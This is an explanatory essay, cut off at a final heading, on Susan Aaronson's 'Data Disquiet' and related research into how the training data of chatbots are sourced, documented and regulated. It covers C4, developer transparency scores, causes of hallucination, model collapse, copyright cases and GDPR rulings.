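# Susan Aaronson's "Data Disquiet" and Her Work on the Data Behind Generative AI

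## Who Susan Aaronson is, and how she came to write about training data

Susan Ariel Aaronson is a research professor of international affairs at George Washington University. She works on trade and on data governance, meaning the laws, institutions and technical practices that determine how people and organisations collect, use, share and delete data. In 2023 and 2024 she published a series of texts on the data that companies use to build chatbots such as ChatGPT. She argued that governments cannot govern chatbots well unless they also govern that data. The main text is *Data Disquiet* (2024), a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank where she is a senior fellow.

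### From trade to data

Aaronson earned a doctorate in economic and business history at Johns Hopkins University in 1993 and, according to her curriculum vitae, spent most of the next two decades on trade policy and its links to human rights and corporate responsibility. Her books include *Trade and the American Dream* (1996) and *Taking Trade to the Streets* (2001). By 2015 she was writing about data that cross borders, which governments had begun to cover in trade agreements. Her 2018 CIGI paper *Data Is Different* called for a new approach to governing those flows, and another CIGI piece, *Data Minefield*, looked at how AI was pushing governments to rethink trade in data.

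Aaronson's work on chatbots draws on this background. She treats data as an unusual economic resource because many people can reuse the same data without using them up, and the same data can be both a commercial asset and a public good. Much of her argument is about who gets to hold data and on what terms.

Since 2019 Aaronson has directed the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub at George Washington University, which teaches policy makers, journalists and the public about data governance through webinars, training and research papers. Its researchers map the data rules of 68 countries and the European Union, using 26 indicators such as whether a country has a data protection law. The fourth annual edition of this mapping placed the United States far behind the other G7 countries, partly because it has no federal data protection law, according to George Washington University's *New Report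 Finds the U.S. Has A Lot of Catching Up* (2024).

Aaronson also leads research on data and AI governance at the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), which supported part of the work on *Data Disquiet*. Two US federal agencies, the National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), set up TRAILS and fund it.

### What goes into a large language model

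A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a system that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The developer gathers text from many sources, removes duplicates and poor material, and splits the rest into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The developer then uses the tokens to train a transformer, a type of neural network, which repeatedly predicts the next token. After each batch of predictions, the software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token more likely. Developers usually then train the model further on smaller sets of examples so that it answers questions and follows instructions instead of merely continuing a passage.

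The first stage of training usually takes 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens of text, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). No team could read that much before using it, so developers depend heavily on records and automated checks for what they know about their training data.

Aaronson sorts training data into two pools. The first holds data that the developer has created, collected, bought or licensed. It can include synthetic data, which are computer-generated data that supplement or replace real data. The developer owns or controls this pool and can treat it as proprietary. The second pool holds data from web scraping, the bulk copying of websites by an automated program. She includes material from open-access websites such as Wikipedia and Reddit, which have no paywall and whose users supply the content, as well as copyrighted and personal material that scrapers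 took without permission.

The division is based on how the developer got the data, so both pools can contain the same kind of data. A newspaper article can be in the first pool because the publisher sold a licence, and in the second because a crawler copied the page. This matters for her later argument because most laws depend on the type of data (personal, copyrighted, public), and a scraped collection mixes all the types.

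### One forum post, from its author to a model

*Website Rank in Common Crawl's C4 AI Dataset* (Tietze, 2023) gives an example of how the second pool fills up. Tietze looked up several personal sites in a list of the websites behind C4, a well-known data set. One of them, a discussion forum about the Zettelkasten method of taking notes, had supplied about 190,000 tokens.

Suppose a member of this forum posts a few paragraphs in early 2019. At that point, the member and the site's owner control the post. The member can edit or delete it, as far as the forum's software allows, and the owner can take it down. The owner can also add a robots.txt file, which lists the pages crawlers should leave alone, though a crawler can ignore it.

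In April 2019 a crawler copies the page for Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly archives a large part of the web and lets anyone use the archive. Common Crawl controls this copy, so if the member deletes the original a month later, the copy remains unless Common Crawl removes it.

Researchers at Google downloaded Common Crawl's text for April 2019 and filtered it to make the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, which they describe in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). Dodge, Sap and colleagues list some of the filters in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). The software dropped lines that lacked closing punctuation or had fewer than three words. It also dropped whole documents that had fewer than five sentences, contained a word from a list of obscenities, or did not register as English with at least 99 percent probability.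 Filtering reduced about 1.1 billion English documents to 365 million. These rules would remove a short reply such as "thanks, that worked" but could keep a post of several full paragraphs.

Google decided what went into C4 and published the scripts for rebuilding the data set, but running them cost thousands of dollars. Dodge and colleagues therefore put a copy online through the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, so anybody could download the whole data set, including the post.

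Finally, a company trains a model on the data. Meta's paper *LLaMA* (2023) lists the training data for the first model of that name. Common Crawl pages that Meta filtered itself made up 67 percent of the mix, and C4 made up another 15 percent, so the same forum page could have reached the model through both. Meta controls the finished weights. Training on the post changed a very large number of them by tiny amounts. The post no longer exists in the weights as a document, and there is no simple way to remove it.

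Common Crawl, citing a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study, reports that at least 64 percent of 47 LLMs published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of its data. It still crawls the web, and its archive for September 2026 holds 2.17 billion pages.

Most of what a reader would want to know about the post is lost when it becomes training data. Aaronson calls the missing record provenance, an account of where data came from and how people have changed them since, and compares it to a chain of custody. Documents in C4 can be traced to a web address, but Dodge and colleagues found that information about authors was often unavailable. They also could not reliably date the texts, so they substituted the date when the Internet Archive first recorded each address. The Archive had only about 65 percent of the addresses.

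### Why accountability is spread thin

Aaronson uses the term "data supply chain" for the people, firms and steps through which data pass from their creators to the developer who trains a model. She relies on Cobbe, Veale and Singh's *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023) for the idea that such a chain weakens accountability.

Cobbe and colleagues begin with what ethicists call the "many hands" problem. When many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. They treat accountability as a working arrangement in which somebody explains their conduct to a regulator, court or similar body that can impose consequences. The arrangement fails if that body picks the wrong party, which is easy to do in a supply chain. Separate organisations each run a piece of the system, with "typically no one actor in overall control". The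 pieces change often, and an organisation may know little about others even one or two steps away.

If the forum member objected, Common Crawl could truthfully answer that it archived a public page, Google that it filtered an archive someone else had made, and Meta that it used publicly available data.

Cobbe and colleagues wrote mostly about the later part of the AI supply chain, where a business rents an AI service from a cloud provider and builds it into a product. They mention data gathering only in passing. Aaronson applied their argument to the people who supply the text, and it fits well there, with the reservation that someone can still be accountable when responsibility is shared. Cobbe and colleagues accept that a single organisation may still be the right one to hold to account, and they point out that large providers arrange their supply chains partly to reduce their own legal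 risk. In the example, Meta chose its sources and knew how they were combined.

Later research has given the idea more empirical support. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to map the links between roughly 9,700 organisations. They too argue that responsibility fragments when many organisations jointly produce a system. But their map covers only organisations, so it leaves out individuals such as the person who wrote the forum post.

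### The evidence in *Barron's*

Aaronson first made this case to a general audience in June 2023, in *How to Regulate AI? Start With the Data*, an article for the financial magazine *Barron's*. She wrote that AI developers prize large data sets, yet US policy makers do not think of data governance as a way to regulate AI. As a counterexample, she cited the European Union and more than 30 other countries, which give people a right not to be subject to automated decisions without their explicit consent. This right shows that data law can apply to AI, but it is weaker support for rules on training data, because it concerns what a system does to people and not the data used to build it.

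To discuss training data, Aaronson turned to C4, a dataset that *The Washington Post* had examined that spring with the Allen Institute. She cited the study's findings that the text came from 15 million websites, that some of those sites sold pirated or counterfeit material, and that the dataset contained large amounts of personal data and some 200 million copyright symbols. She concluded that a firm relying on such a collection could not know whether its contents were accurate or complete. She asked Congress to pass a privacy law, set disclosure rules for companies and reexamine web scraping.

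*Post* journalists Szu Yu Chen and Kevin Schaul explained the method in Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources that make AI chatbots sound so smart*. They started with the 1,000 largest domains, found that these accounted for only 8 percent of the tokens, and went back to the Allen Institute for the full list of 15.7 million domains. With help from the analytics firm Similarweb, they sorted about two-thirds of them into categories; many of the others were no longer online. The copyright figure came from a text search for the symbol "©".

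Aaronson describes that last number as 200 million instances of copyrighted data, but a search for the copyright symbol does not count works. One page may carry the symbol several times, while a forum post is normally under copyright without carrying it at all. The figure is good evidence that C4 contains a great deal of protected material, but it does not reliably measure how much. The filters that Dodge and colleagues describe test whether a page looks like ordinary English prose, and none of them checks for ownership or consent.

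The article also calls C4 a "learning model", but it is a data set, a collection of text used to train models. The mistake obscures what the study could establish. Chen and Schaul documented a single collection from 2019, which the *Post* studied because it was available. C4 was used to train models including LLaMA and Google's T5, but OpenAI had given no details of the data set behind GPT-4, its newest model at the time, so nobody outside the company could run the same check on it.

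### From "Data Dysphoria" to "Data Disquiet"

Nearly eleven weeks after the *Barron's* article, on 30 August 2023, Aaronson released a working paper through her university's Institute for International Economic Policy. In it Aaronson (2023), in *Data Dysphoria*, moved from one data set to the data supply chain as a whole and asked four questions:

1. How does web scraping affect people and firms that hold copyrights?
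2. How does it affect people whom privacy and data protection laws ought to protect?
3. What has it revealed about the lack of protection for those who write for open-access websites, and for the sites themselves?
4. What does the debate over open and closed LLMs reveal about the lack of clear, universal rules on the quality and validity of data sets?

A closed model is one whose developer keeps its training data, design and weights secret. The paper's subtitle uses the term "large learning models" for what nearly everyone else calls large language models, as Aaronson herself does in the abstract.

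She compared governments that had already acted on scraping, LLMs or generative AI, and acknowledged that they were not a representative sample. She found that some had responded to particular worries, but none seemed to be looking at the problem "systemically". By this she meant that policy makers should recognise that a chatbot draws on data from many sources with many different owners, and should govern it across government departments and academic disciplines, taking into account the concerns of the people affected.

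Aaronson's *The Data Governance Gaps*, a slide presentation from about the autumn of 2023, distinguishes enforcement problems from governance gaps. Copyright and personal data present enforcement problems because laws cover them, but an opaque supply chain makes those laws hard to apply. People who write for Reddit or Wikipedia face a governance gap because, in her view, they have no protection to enforce.

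When CIGI published *Data Disquiet* in March 2024, the first three questions had hardly changed, but Aaronson had revised the fourth. In the new introduction, she drops open and closed models from that question and says directly that no clear and universal rules ensure the "accuracy, completeness and representativeness" of the data behind chatbots. The revision was not thorough, since the heading of the matching section later in the paper still mentions the debate over open- and closed-source LLMs.

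The new wording is better. "Open" often describes a model whose weights anyone can download, and, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) points out, open weights do not mean open data. Even a fully open data set can be flawed. Anyone can inspect C4, and when Dodge and colleagues did, they estimated that India, which has the world's second-largest English-speaking population, had 3.4 percent as many pages in it as the United States, and Nigeria had 0.03 percent. They used server locations, which only roughly indicate where writers live, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

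## The March 2024 argument that secret training data make chatbots unreliable

In *Data Disquiet*, Aaronson ties the reliability of chatbots to what outsiders can learn about training data. Her argument runs in five steps:

1. Developers keep most details of their training data secret.
2. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the data are accurate, complete and representative of the world's people.
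3. Flawed data, along with wrong assumptions in the model, cause chatbots to produce plausible false statements, known as hallucinations.
4. Governments regulate data by type, with one law for personal data and another for copyrighted work, and so miss the mix that a developer actually uses.
5. Governments therefore need a systemic approach, with rules that aim for accurate, complete, representative and transparent data sets whatever types of data they contain.

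Suppose a scraped dataset contains medical forum posts and newspaper articles. A privacy regulator can ask whether the developer had a legal basis for using the posts, and a court can ask whether copying the articles infringed copyright. Neither has to ask whether the medical advice is correct or which countries the dataset leaves out. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which Aaronson's paper discusses, are a partial exception because they require providers to improve the truthfulness, accuracy and diversity of their training data.

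Aaronson's study is qualitative and describes what governments did. Her sample is unrepresentative because it includes only governments that had already acted, but this does little harm to her main finding, since governments that had done nothing are unlikely to have had a systemic approach either. A bigger weakness is that she gives no clear test for when a policy counts as systemic, so it is hard to say what evidence would prove her wrong. She relies on other researchers for the claim that bad data cause false outputs and does not measure the effect herself.

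### What OpenAI and Meta disclosed up to 2023

Evidence of growing secrecy comes from the papers developers publish alongside their models. In 2018 OpenAI disclosed that it had trained its first GPT model on BooksCorpus, a collection of more than 7,000 unpublished books in genres such as fantasy and romance. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI mentioned only publicly available data and data licensed from third parties. It declined to explain how it had built the data set, or even say how large the model was, citing competition and safety.

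Meta became less open about its training data within a year. For the first LLaMA model, it named its sources, including Common Crawl and C4, and published the percentage of data that came from each. For LLaMA 2, it released the weights and code but described the training data only as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources", totaling 2 trillion tokens. Meta said it had left out data from its own products and from some sites with a lot of personal information, but it did not name those sites.

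Aaronson calls Meta "only slightly more specific" than OpenAI, which is unfair to the first LLaMA paper. That paper named C4, a dataset anyone can download and inspect, as *The Washington Post* did. Meta's second paper referred to "publicly available sources", which is too vague for readers to check. The contrast between the two papers supports her case more strongly than she suggests.

Aaronson also gives an economic explanation for the secrecy. Citing staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, she estimates that only about 20 firms have the cloud infrastructure, computing power, capital and data to build LLMs. She draws on the economists Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern for the idea that a firm which gains control of data early may keep a lasting lead over its rivals, because more data lets it improve its algorithms faster and win more of the market. Such a firm has good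 reason to collect as much data as it can and reveal little about them. OpenAI's terms of use barred customers from trying to reverse-engineer its models.

This explanation fits the data that firms own or license better than it fits scraped text, since anyone can use Common Crawl's archive. Early control of data also has not shut out newcomers. DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in 2023, soon became one of the best-known developers of open-weight models.

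### What developers disclose now

Aaronson later went back to developers' documents with Michael Moreno, a colleague at the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub. Moreno and Aaronson (2025), in *Do AI Chatbot Firms Practice What They Preach?*, reported significant gaps between what four companies said about responsible AI and what they did. A longer version followed in February 2026. For it, Aaronson and Moreno (2026), in *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, studied OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek in three ways. They read the companies' websites and terms of use, examined their technical documents, and put the same five prompts to an older and a newer model from each company. The prompts covered:

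- the responsibilities of AI systems towards users;
- the response to a user who mentions self-harm;
- the handling of abusive input;
- the use of personal data to train future models;
- the sharing or sale of user data.

The study mainly examines how the companies treat users, but it also records how they describe their training data. Google lists web documents, code, images, audio and video. OpenAI lists the public internet, partnerships with third parties, and data from users. xAI lists similar sources, plus data from contractors and data it generates itself. Aaronson and Moreno found extensive detail on the architecture and training methods of DeepSeek's model, but their summary names no data sources. The listed categories are all broad, and none would lead an outsider to a particular collection as the name BooksCorpus did.

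The companies' websites were clearer about user data than their chatbots were. According to Aaronson and Moreno, all four companies state on their websites that they use personal data, and Google offers an opt-out. Aaronson and Moreno's account of DeepSeek is inconsistent, because a table lists no opt-out but the text describes one by email. The chatbots' answers conflicted even when they came from the same company's models. GPT-4o's answer was that OpenAI does not train on conversations unless users opt in, while GPT-5's was that it may do so unless they opt out. The answer from DeepSeek's R1 model was that the company does not train on personal data from conversations, while the later V3.2 model's answer was that it does.

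These answers are weak evidence of what the companies do. Aaronson and Moreno acknowledge that a chatbot generates plausible text and is not designed to give verified information about its own system. But the conflicting answers show that users cannot rely on a chatbot to make up for missing documentation.

In a larger study, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of transparency. Foundation models, which include the LLMs behind chatbots, are large models that developers can adapt to many uses. Two researchers scored each indicator independently, and the companies could then dispute the results. The average total was 40.69 out of 100.

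Twelve of the indicators cover how a company acquired its data, including the names of its largest licensed sources. The average score on these was 31 percent. Another five cover the data's size, languages and subject areas, whether any third party has access, and whether the description is detailed enough for someone else to rebuild the data set. The average score on these five was 15 percent, the lowest for any topic in the index, and eight companies scored zero. The table shows Wan and colleagues' scores for seven of the 13 companies.

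| Company and model | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 33% | 0% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 33% | 20% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 25% | 0% |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 17% | 20% |
| OpenAI, o3 | 8% | 0% |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 0% | 0% |

Meta earned its 20 percent by disclosing only one property of its data set, the size. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta also released no technical report for Llama 4. This continued the retreat that Aaronson saw between the first two LLaMA models. Among the six companies included in every edition of the index since 2023, Meta and OpenAI held the top two places in 2023 and the bottom two in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

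The overall trend is less certain than these rankings suggest. The average fell from 58 in 2024, but Wan and colleagues had replaced or revised all but nine of the indicators and made several of them stricter. Of the companies contacted, 30 percent agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent the year before. The index covers models that were current in May 2025, so it does not show what companies disclose about newer ones.

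Even so, the low data scores support Aaronson's claim that outsiders cannot check most training data. IBM's perfect scores show that a company can disclose far more. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage openness, but they attribute much of the difference between companies to choice. The index measures only disclosure, so a company could score well by fully describing a poor data set.

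### Who is missing from the data

Aaronson's concern about representativeness would remain even if every developer published its sources, because scrapers can copy only what is on the web, and people who are offline don't write any of it. Aaronson cites 2022 figures from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies. Between 80 and 90 percent of people used the internet in Europe, the Americas and the Commonwealth of Independent States, compared with 70 percent in the Arab states, 64 percent in Asia and the Pacific, and 40 percent in Africa. About 34 percent of the world's population was offline, mostly in rural parts of developing countries. The ITU estimated that this share had fallen to roughly a quarter, or 2.2 billion people, by 2025.

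Being online does not guarantee that people are represented in the training data, however. Hundreds of millions of Indians used the internet when Google built C4, yet that English-only collection held relatively few pages from India. Figures on internet access therefore show who could not have contributed, but which online people are represented depends largely on developers' choices of sources, languages and filters. Aaronson makes a related point, citing a warning from the National Institute of Standards and Technology that developers may choose data because they are easy to get, even when they are unsuitable. She also cites a Mozilla study by Stefan Baack, who found that sites such as Facebook and *The New York Times* block Common Crawl, so its archive does not represent the web.

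Outsiders can rarely examine these choices. The scores published by Wan and colleagues imply that at least 11 of the 13 companies did not disclose which languages their data contain and in what proportions.

### Whether flawed data cause false answers

Aaronson opens *Data Disquiet* with a chatbot error that led to a legal ruling. In 2022, a customer asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date on the ticket. The customer bought a ticket and applied, but the airline refused. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to refund part of the fare (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*).

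The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The tribunal did not discuss training data, and it noted that the airline had not explained what kind of chatbot it was, so the case does not establish that an LLM was involved. Air Canada had also published the correct policy elsewhere on its website. The case is a good example of a company's liability for its chatbot, which is how Aaronson and Moreno use it in 2026, but it is not evidence that flawed data cause false answers.

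In her glossary, Aaronson defines hallucinations by their cause, as errors that arise because a model was built on incomplete, inaccurate or unrepresentative data, or on incorrect assumptions, or both. The most direct challenge to this definition comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), in which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that a model would make errors even if its training data contained none. They published a revised version in *Nature* in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

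Their proof links generating true statements to recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from error-free training data and half are false ones chosen at random. Any LLM can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Those above a certain threshold count as "valid" and the others as "false". Kalai and colleagues proved that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

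The error rate is the probability that the model generates a false statement, and the misclassification rate is the share of the test it gets wrong. |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and false statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability of the statements above the threshold under the model and their total probability in the training data. Both subtracted terms are often small. A birthday, for example, has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, and the first stage of training, next-token prediction, tends to reduce δ. When both terms are small, a model that often fails to tell true statements from false ones must also generate many false ones.

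Birthdays are hard for a model to get right because no pattern connects a name to a date. According to Kalai and colleagues, if 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has completed only this first stage should get at least about 20 percent of birthday facts wrong. They adapt a method of Alan Turing's, which uses the share of items seen only once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen. A model rarely gets a country's capital wrong, because the training data repeat it many times.

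Developers then train the model further, partly to remove such errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests hinder this by rewarding guesses. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10 percent chance of being right would score 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by answering "I don't know". If benchmarks deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average.

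For the *Nature* article, the researchers tested a simple remedy on four leading models, using 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered a question twice and withheld its answer if the two responses disagreed. Errors fell without any change to the training data, but accuracy also fell, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected the remedy. When they stated the scoring rule in the question and rewarded models for abstaining, the remedy improved the scores.

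This weakens Aaronson's causal claim but does not fully refute it. Kalai and colleagues accept that models can repeat falsehoods from their training data, and they cite studies of conspiracy theories and medical misinformation. Their result is a minimum error rate, and false data may push the rate higher by an amount the theory does not estimate. An earlier version by Kalai and Santosh Vempala could not account for this effect because, as *Innovation* (2026) points out, it defines a "fact" as anything that can appear in the source documents. Under that definition, a model that repeated a falsehood from those documents would not count as hallucinating.

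The birthday example also supports her concern about incomplete data, since the model errs on facts that the data rarely or never contain. It suggests that models will be least reliable about the people and places that the web covers least. But no developer can collect every fact several times over, so no data set could be "complete". Aaronson's more modest hope, that knowing more about training data would help to "limit hallucinations", holds up better. Meta evidently shared it, because it gave extra weight to the most factual sources for LLaMA 2 to "dampen hallucinations". Counting how many facts appear only once also requires access to the data, and OpenAI, where three of the 2025 paper's four authors worked, does not give outsiders that access.

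Aaronson also warns of model collapse. As chatbots fill the web with text, scrapers collect it and developers train new models on it. She cites a 2023 paper by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues for the claim that this invariably causes "irreversible defects". A model tends to underproduce the rarer material in its training data, so a second model that learns from its output is trained on even less of it. After several rounds, the rare material disappears and the output becomes repetitive or meaningless.

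"Invariably" is too strong. In Shumailov and colleagues' own experiments with a small language model, keeping a tenth of the original data in each round greatly reduced the damage. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that performance kept getting worse when they replaced the old data with the latest model's output each time, but that the models did not collapse when they kept all the earlier data and added the new output to it. For a simple type of model, they also proved that the error stays below a fixed limit no matter how many rounds follow.

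This remedy requires a developer to keep plenty of human writing in the training data. Developers can easily find it in text archived before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. For later text, they need a way to tell whether a person wrote it, and scraped pages rarely come with the provenance records that Aaronson asks for.

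## Copyright, personal data and unpaid contributors: the gaps she named and later rulings

Three of Aaronson's four questions in *Data Disquiet* concern the people whose material scrapers copy: copyright holders, people whose personal data are online, and unpaid contributors to open-access websites. Courts and regulators have since decided several disputes over copyright and personal data, but they have done much less for unpaid contributors, whose position has changed mainly through contracts between websites and AI companies.

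### Copyright rules in four jurisdictions

Aaronson traces the copyright problem to developers who neither document their sources nor make sure they have the right to use them. Developers also face very different rules across countries, and the table compares four jurisdictions she discusses. "Mining" means text and data mining, the use of software to find patterns in large collections of material.

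| Jurisdiction | What the law allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Mining without the rights holder's permission, under a 2018 law | The purpose must not be to enjoy the work or let others enjoy it, and the use must not unreasonably harm the rights holder |
| Singapore | Copying for computational analysis, including machine learning, whether commercial or not | The developer must have lawful access to the work |
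| European Union | Mining of publicly accessible works, under a 2019 directive | Rights holders can opt out by machine-readable means |
| United States | Whatever a court accepts as fair use | A judge weighs the purpose of the use, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market |

A developer in Japan or Singapore can largely tell before training whether its copying is lawful, while a developer in the United States may not find out until somebody sues.

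Aaronson makes the American position sound more settled than it was. She writes that US courts "have upheld the right to scrape as a form of fair use", provided that nobody uses the data to cause harm. Her footnote does not support this, because it cites the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against unauthorised access to computers. The main case is *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), which Castro (2026) describes in *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI*, a report for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. A federal appeals court concluded that scraping public LinkedIn profiles probably does not violate the Act, because no password or similar barrier protects them.

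That ruling addresses whether a company may visit a page with a crawler, not whether it may copy what it finds there. The law firm guide Ropes & Gray's *Web Scraping in the Age of AI* (2026) lists copyright, breach of contract and computer access as separate claims that a scraper can face. LinkedIn later won on its breach of contract claim.

Aaronson could have found better support in older cases about search engines. In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), for example, the same appeals court held that Google could probably rely on fair use for the thumbnails in its image search results. But unlike a search engine, which sends people to the source, a chatbot may replace it. Later in her paper, Aaronson says it is unclear whether scraping for chatbots is fair use, which was accurate in March 2024.

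### What the courts have decided since

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the company over books it had used to train its chatbot, Claude. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books and scanning print copies Anthropic had bought were fair use, but that downloading millions of pirated books to build a permanent library was not. Anthropic then settled, and another judge approved the terms in July 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), the company will pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books.

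This outcome supports Aaronson's emphasis on provenance. Anthropic faced such a large claim because of where it got the copies, and a developer that kept and checked records of its sources could have foreseen the risk. But authors gain little from the ruling if a developer buys one copy of each book and trains on it.

Alsup's view of training does not bind other courts. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but his reason was that the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. He thought a flood of AI-written books could cause such harm in other cases. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) stresses that both decisions depended on the facts before the court.

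The first appeals court to rule on the question sided with the copyright holder. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, had trained a legal search tool on material derived from the headnotes in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database. Headnotes are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. In September 2026, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that the use was not fair, because ROSS wanted to compete directly with Thomson Reuters and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. Better records of provenance would not have helped ROSS, because it lost over the product it meant to build.

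Lawyers disagree about how far this reasoning extends. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed that the case did not involve generative AI. Madigan (2026) argues the copyright owners' side in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's treatment of the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways.

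*Bartz* and *Kadrey* concerned books, and *Ross* concerned a database, so none of them settles whether a developer may scrape ordinary web pages to train a chatbot. *The New York Times v. OpenAI* is a closer test. The newspaper sued in December 2023, and other news publishers have joined the case. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that by November 2026 the publishers were asserting rights in 10.8 million works and waiting for a judge to decide whether to resolve fair use without a trial. The US government has backed OpenAI's fair-use defence.

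Rijo also describes a brief supporting neither side from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The foundation argues that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in a chatbot's answers probably is not. A chatbot can do this with pages it was never trained on, so rules about training data would not cover the practice, even though it may drive away more of publishers' readers than training does.

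In Germany, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, won a case against OpenAI in the Munich Regional Court in November 2025. The court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs, since simple prompts produced them nearly word for word. It ruled that the memorised lyrics were copies inside the model and that the copyright exception for text and data mining did not cover them. The German music site laut.de reports in *KI-Urteil* (2026) that OpenAI's appeal was still pending at the end of July 2026, when the same court ruled largely in GEMA's favour against the music generator Suno.

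Aaronson had doubted that the EU exception fully resolved whether developers may use copyrighted work, and the Munich ruling supports her doubt. However, the ruling will help some rights holders much more than others, because models are far more likely to memorise text that appears many times in the training data, as popular lyrics do, than a forum post that appears once or twice.

### Personal data and the limits of consent

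Aaronson gives three reasons why consent does little for people whose data end up in a chatbot:

- Many people do not know that a post they wrote for one purpose could become training data.
- Developers that rely on scraped pages have no direct contact with the people on those pages, so they cannot easily ask or even notify them.
- Anyone who suspects that a model used their data would find it extremely difficult to prove.

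All three are plausible, but they matter less under European law than she implies. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, consent is only one of several grounds for using personal data. Another is "legitimate interest". Castro explains that this requires an organisation to show that its interests outweigh the privacy interests of the people concerned. A developer can rely on this ground without asking those people for consent.

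Italy was the first Western country to test how the GDPR applies to ChatGPT. In March 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked access to the chatbot there. The Garante said it would lift the order if OpenAI introduced age checks, explained its use of data more clearly, let people object to that use, and based training on either consent or legitimate interest instead of its contract with users. OpenAI announced new privacy controls, and the service returned about four weeks after the ban began.

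The Garante continued its investigation and in December 2024 fined OpenAI 15 million euros. It found, among other things, that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data before identifying an adequate legal basis and had not properly informed people. It also ordered a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal. The 2023 changes are therefore firmer evidence than the fine of what a regulator can achieve. They gave people more information and a way to object, but did not require OpenAI to get consent from everyone whose words it had scraped.

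The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a similar position in its Opinion 28/2024. The opinion allows developers to rely on legitimate interest if they pass three tests. The interest must be lawful and clearly defined, the developer must need the personal data to pursue it, and people's rights must not outweigh it. For scraped data, regulators should consider whether people could reasonably have expected this use and whether they knew their data were online. Safeguards such as leaving out certain sites or offering an opt-out can help the developer pass the third test. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, a regulator may in some cases order it to delete the data set or the model.

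This approach changes the effect of Aaronson's three obstacles. People's ignorance now counts against the developer, because nobody can reasonably expect a use they have never heard of. Proof is also less of an obstacle when a regulator investigates, since the GDPR requires an organisation to be able to show that it complied. The lack of contact is harder to solve, because an opt-out is of little use to people who do not know that a developer has their data.

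Castro doubts that governments should regulate the collection of public data. Castro's report recommends that they focus on harmful outputs, such as chatbot answers that reveal private information, on the grounds that models do not store documents in a retrievable form. Rules on outputs would be easier to enforce, since a regulator can test a chatbot without seeing its training data. But the Munich court found that models can reproduce some of their training text. Data is also hard to remove from a trained model, as Castro acknowledges, which is a good reason to deal with sensitive data before training. Castro partly accepts this, proposing legal protection for developers that filter out such data and respect websites' opt-outs.

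### Reddit and the people who write for free

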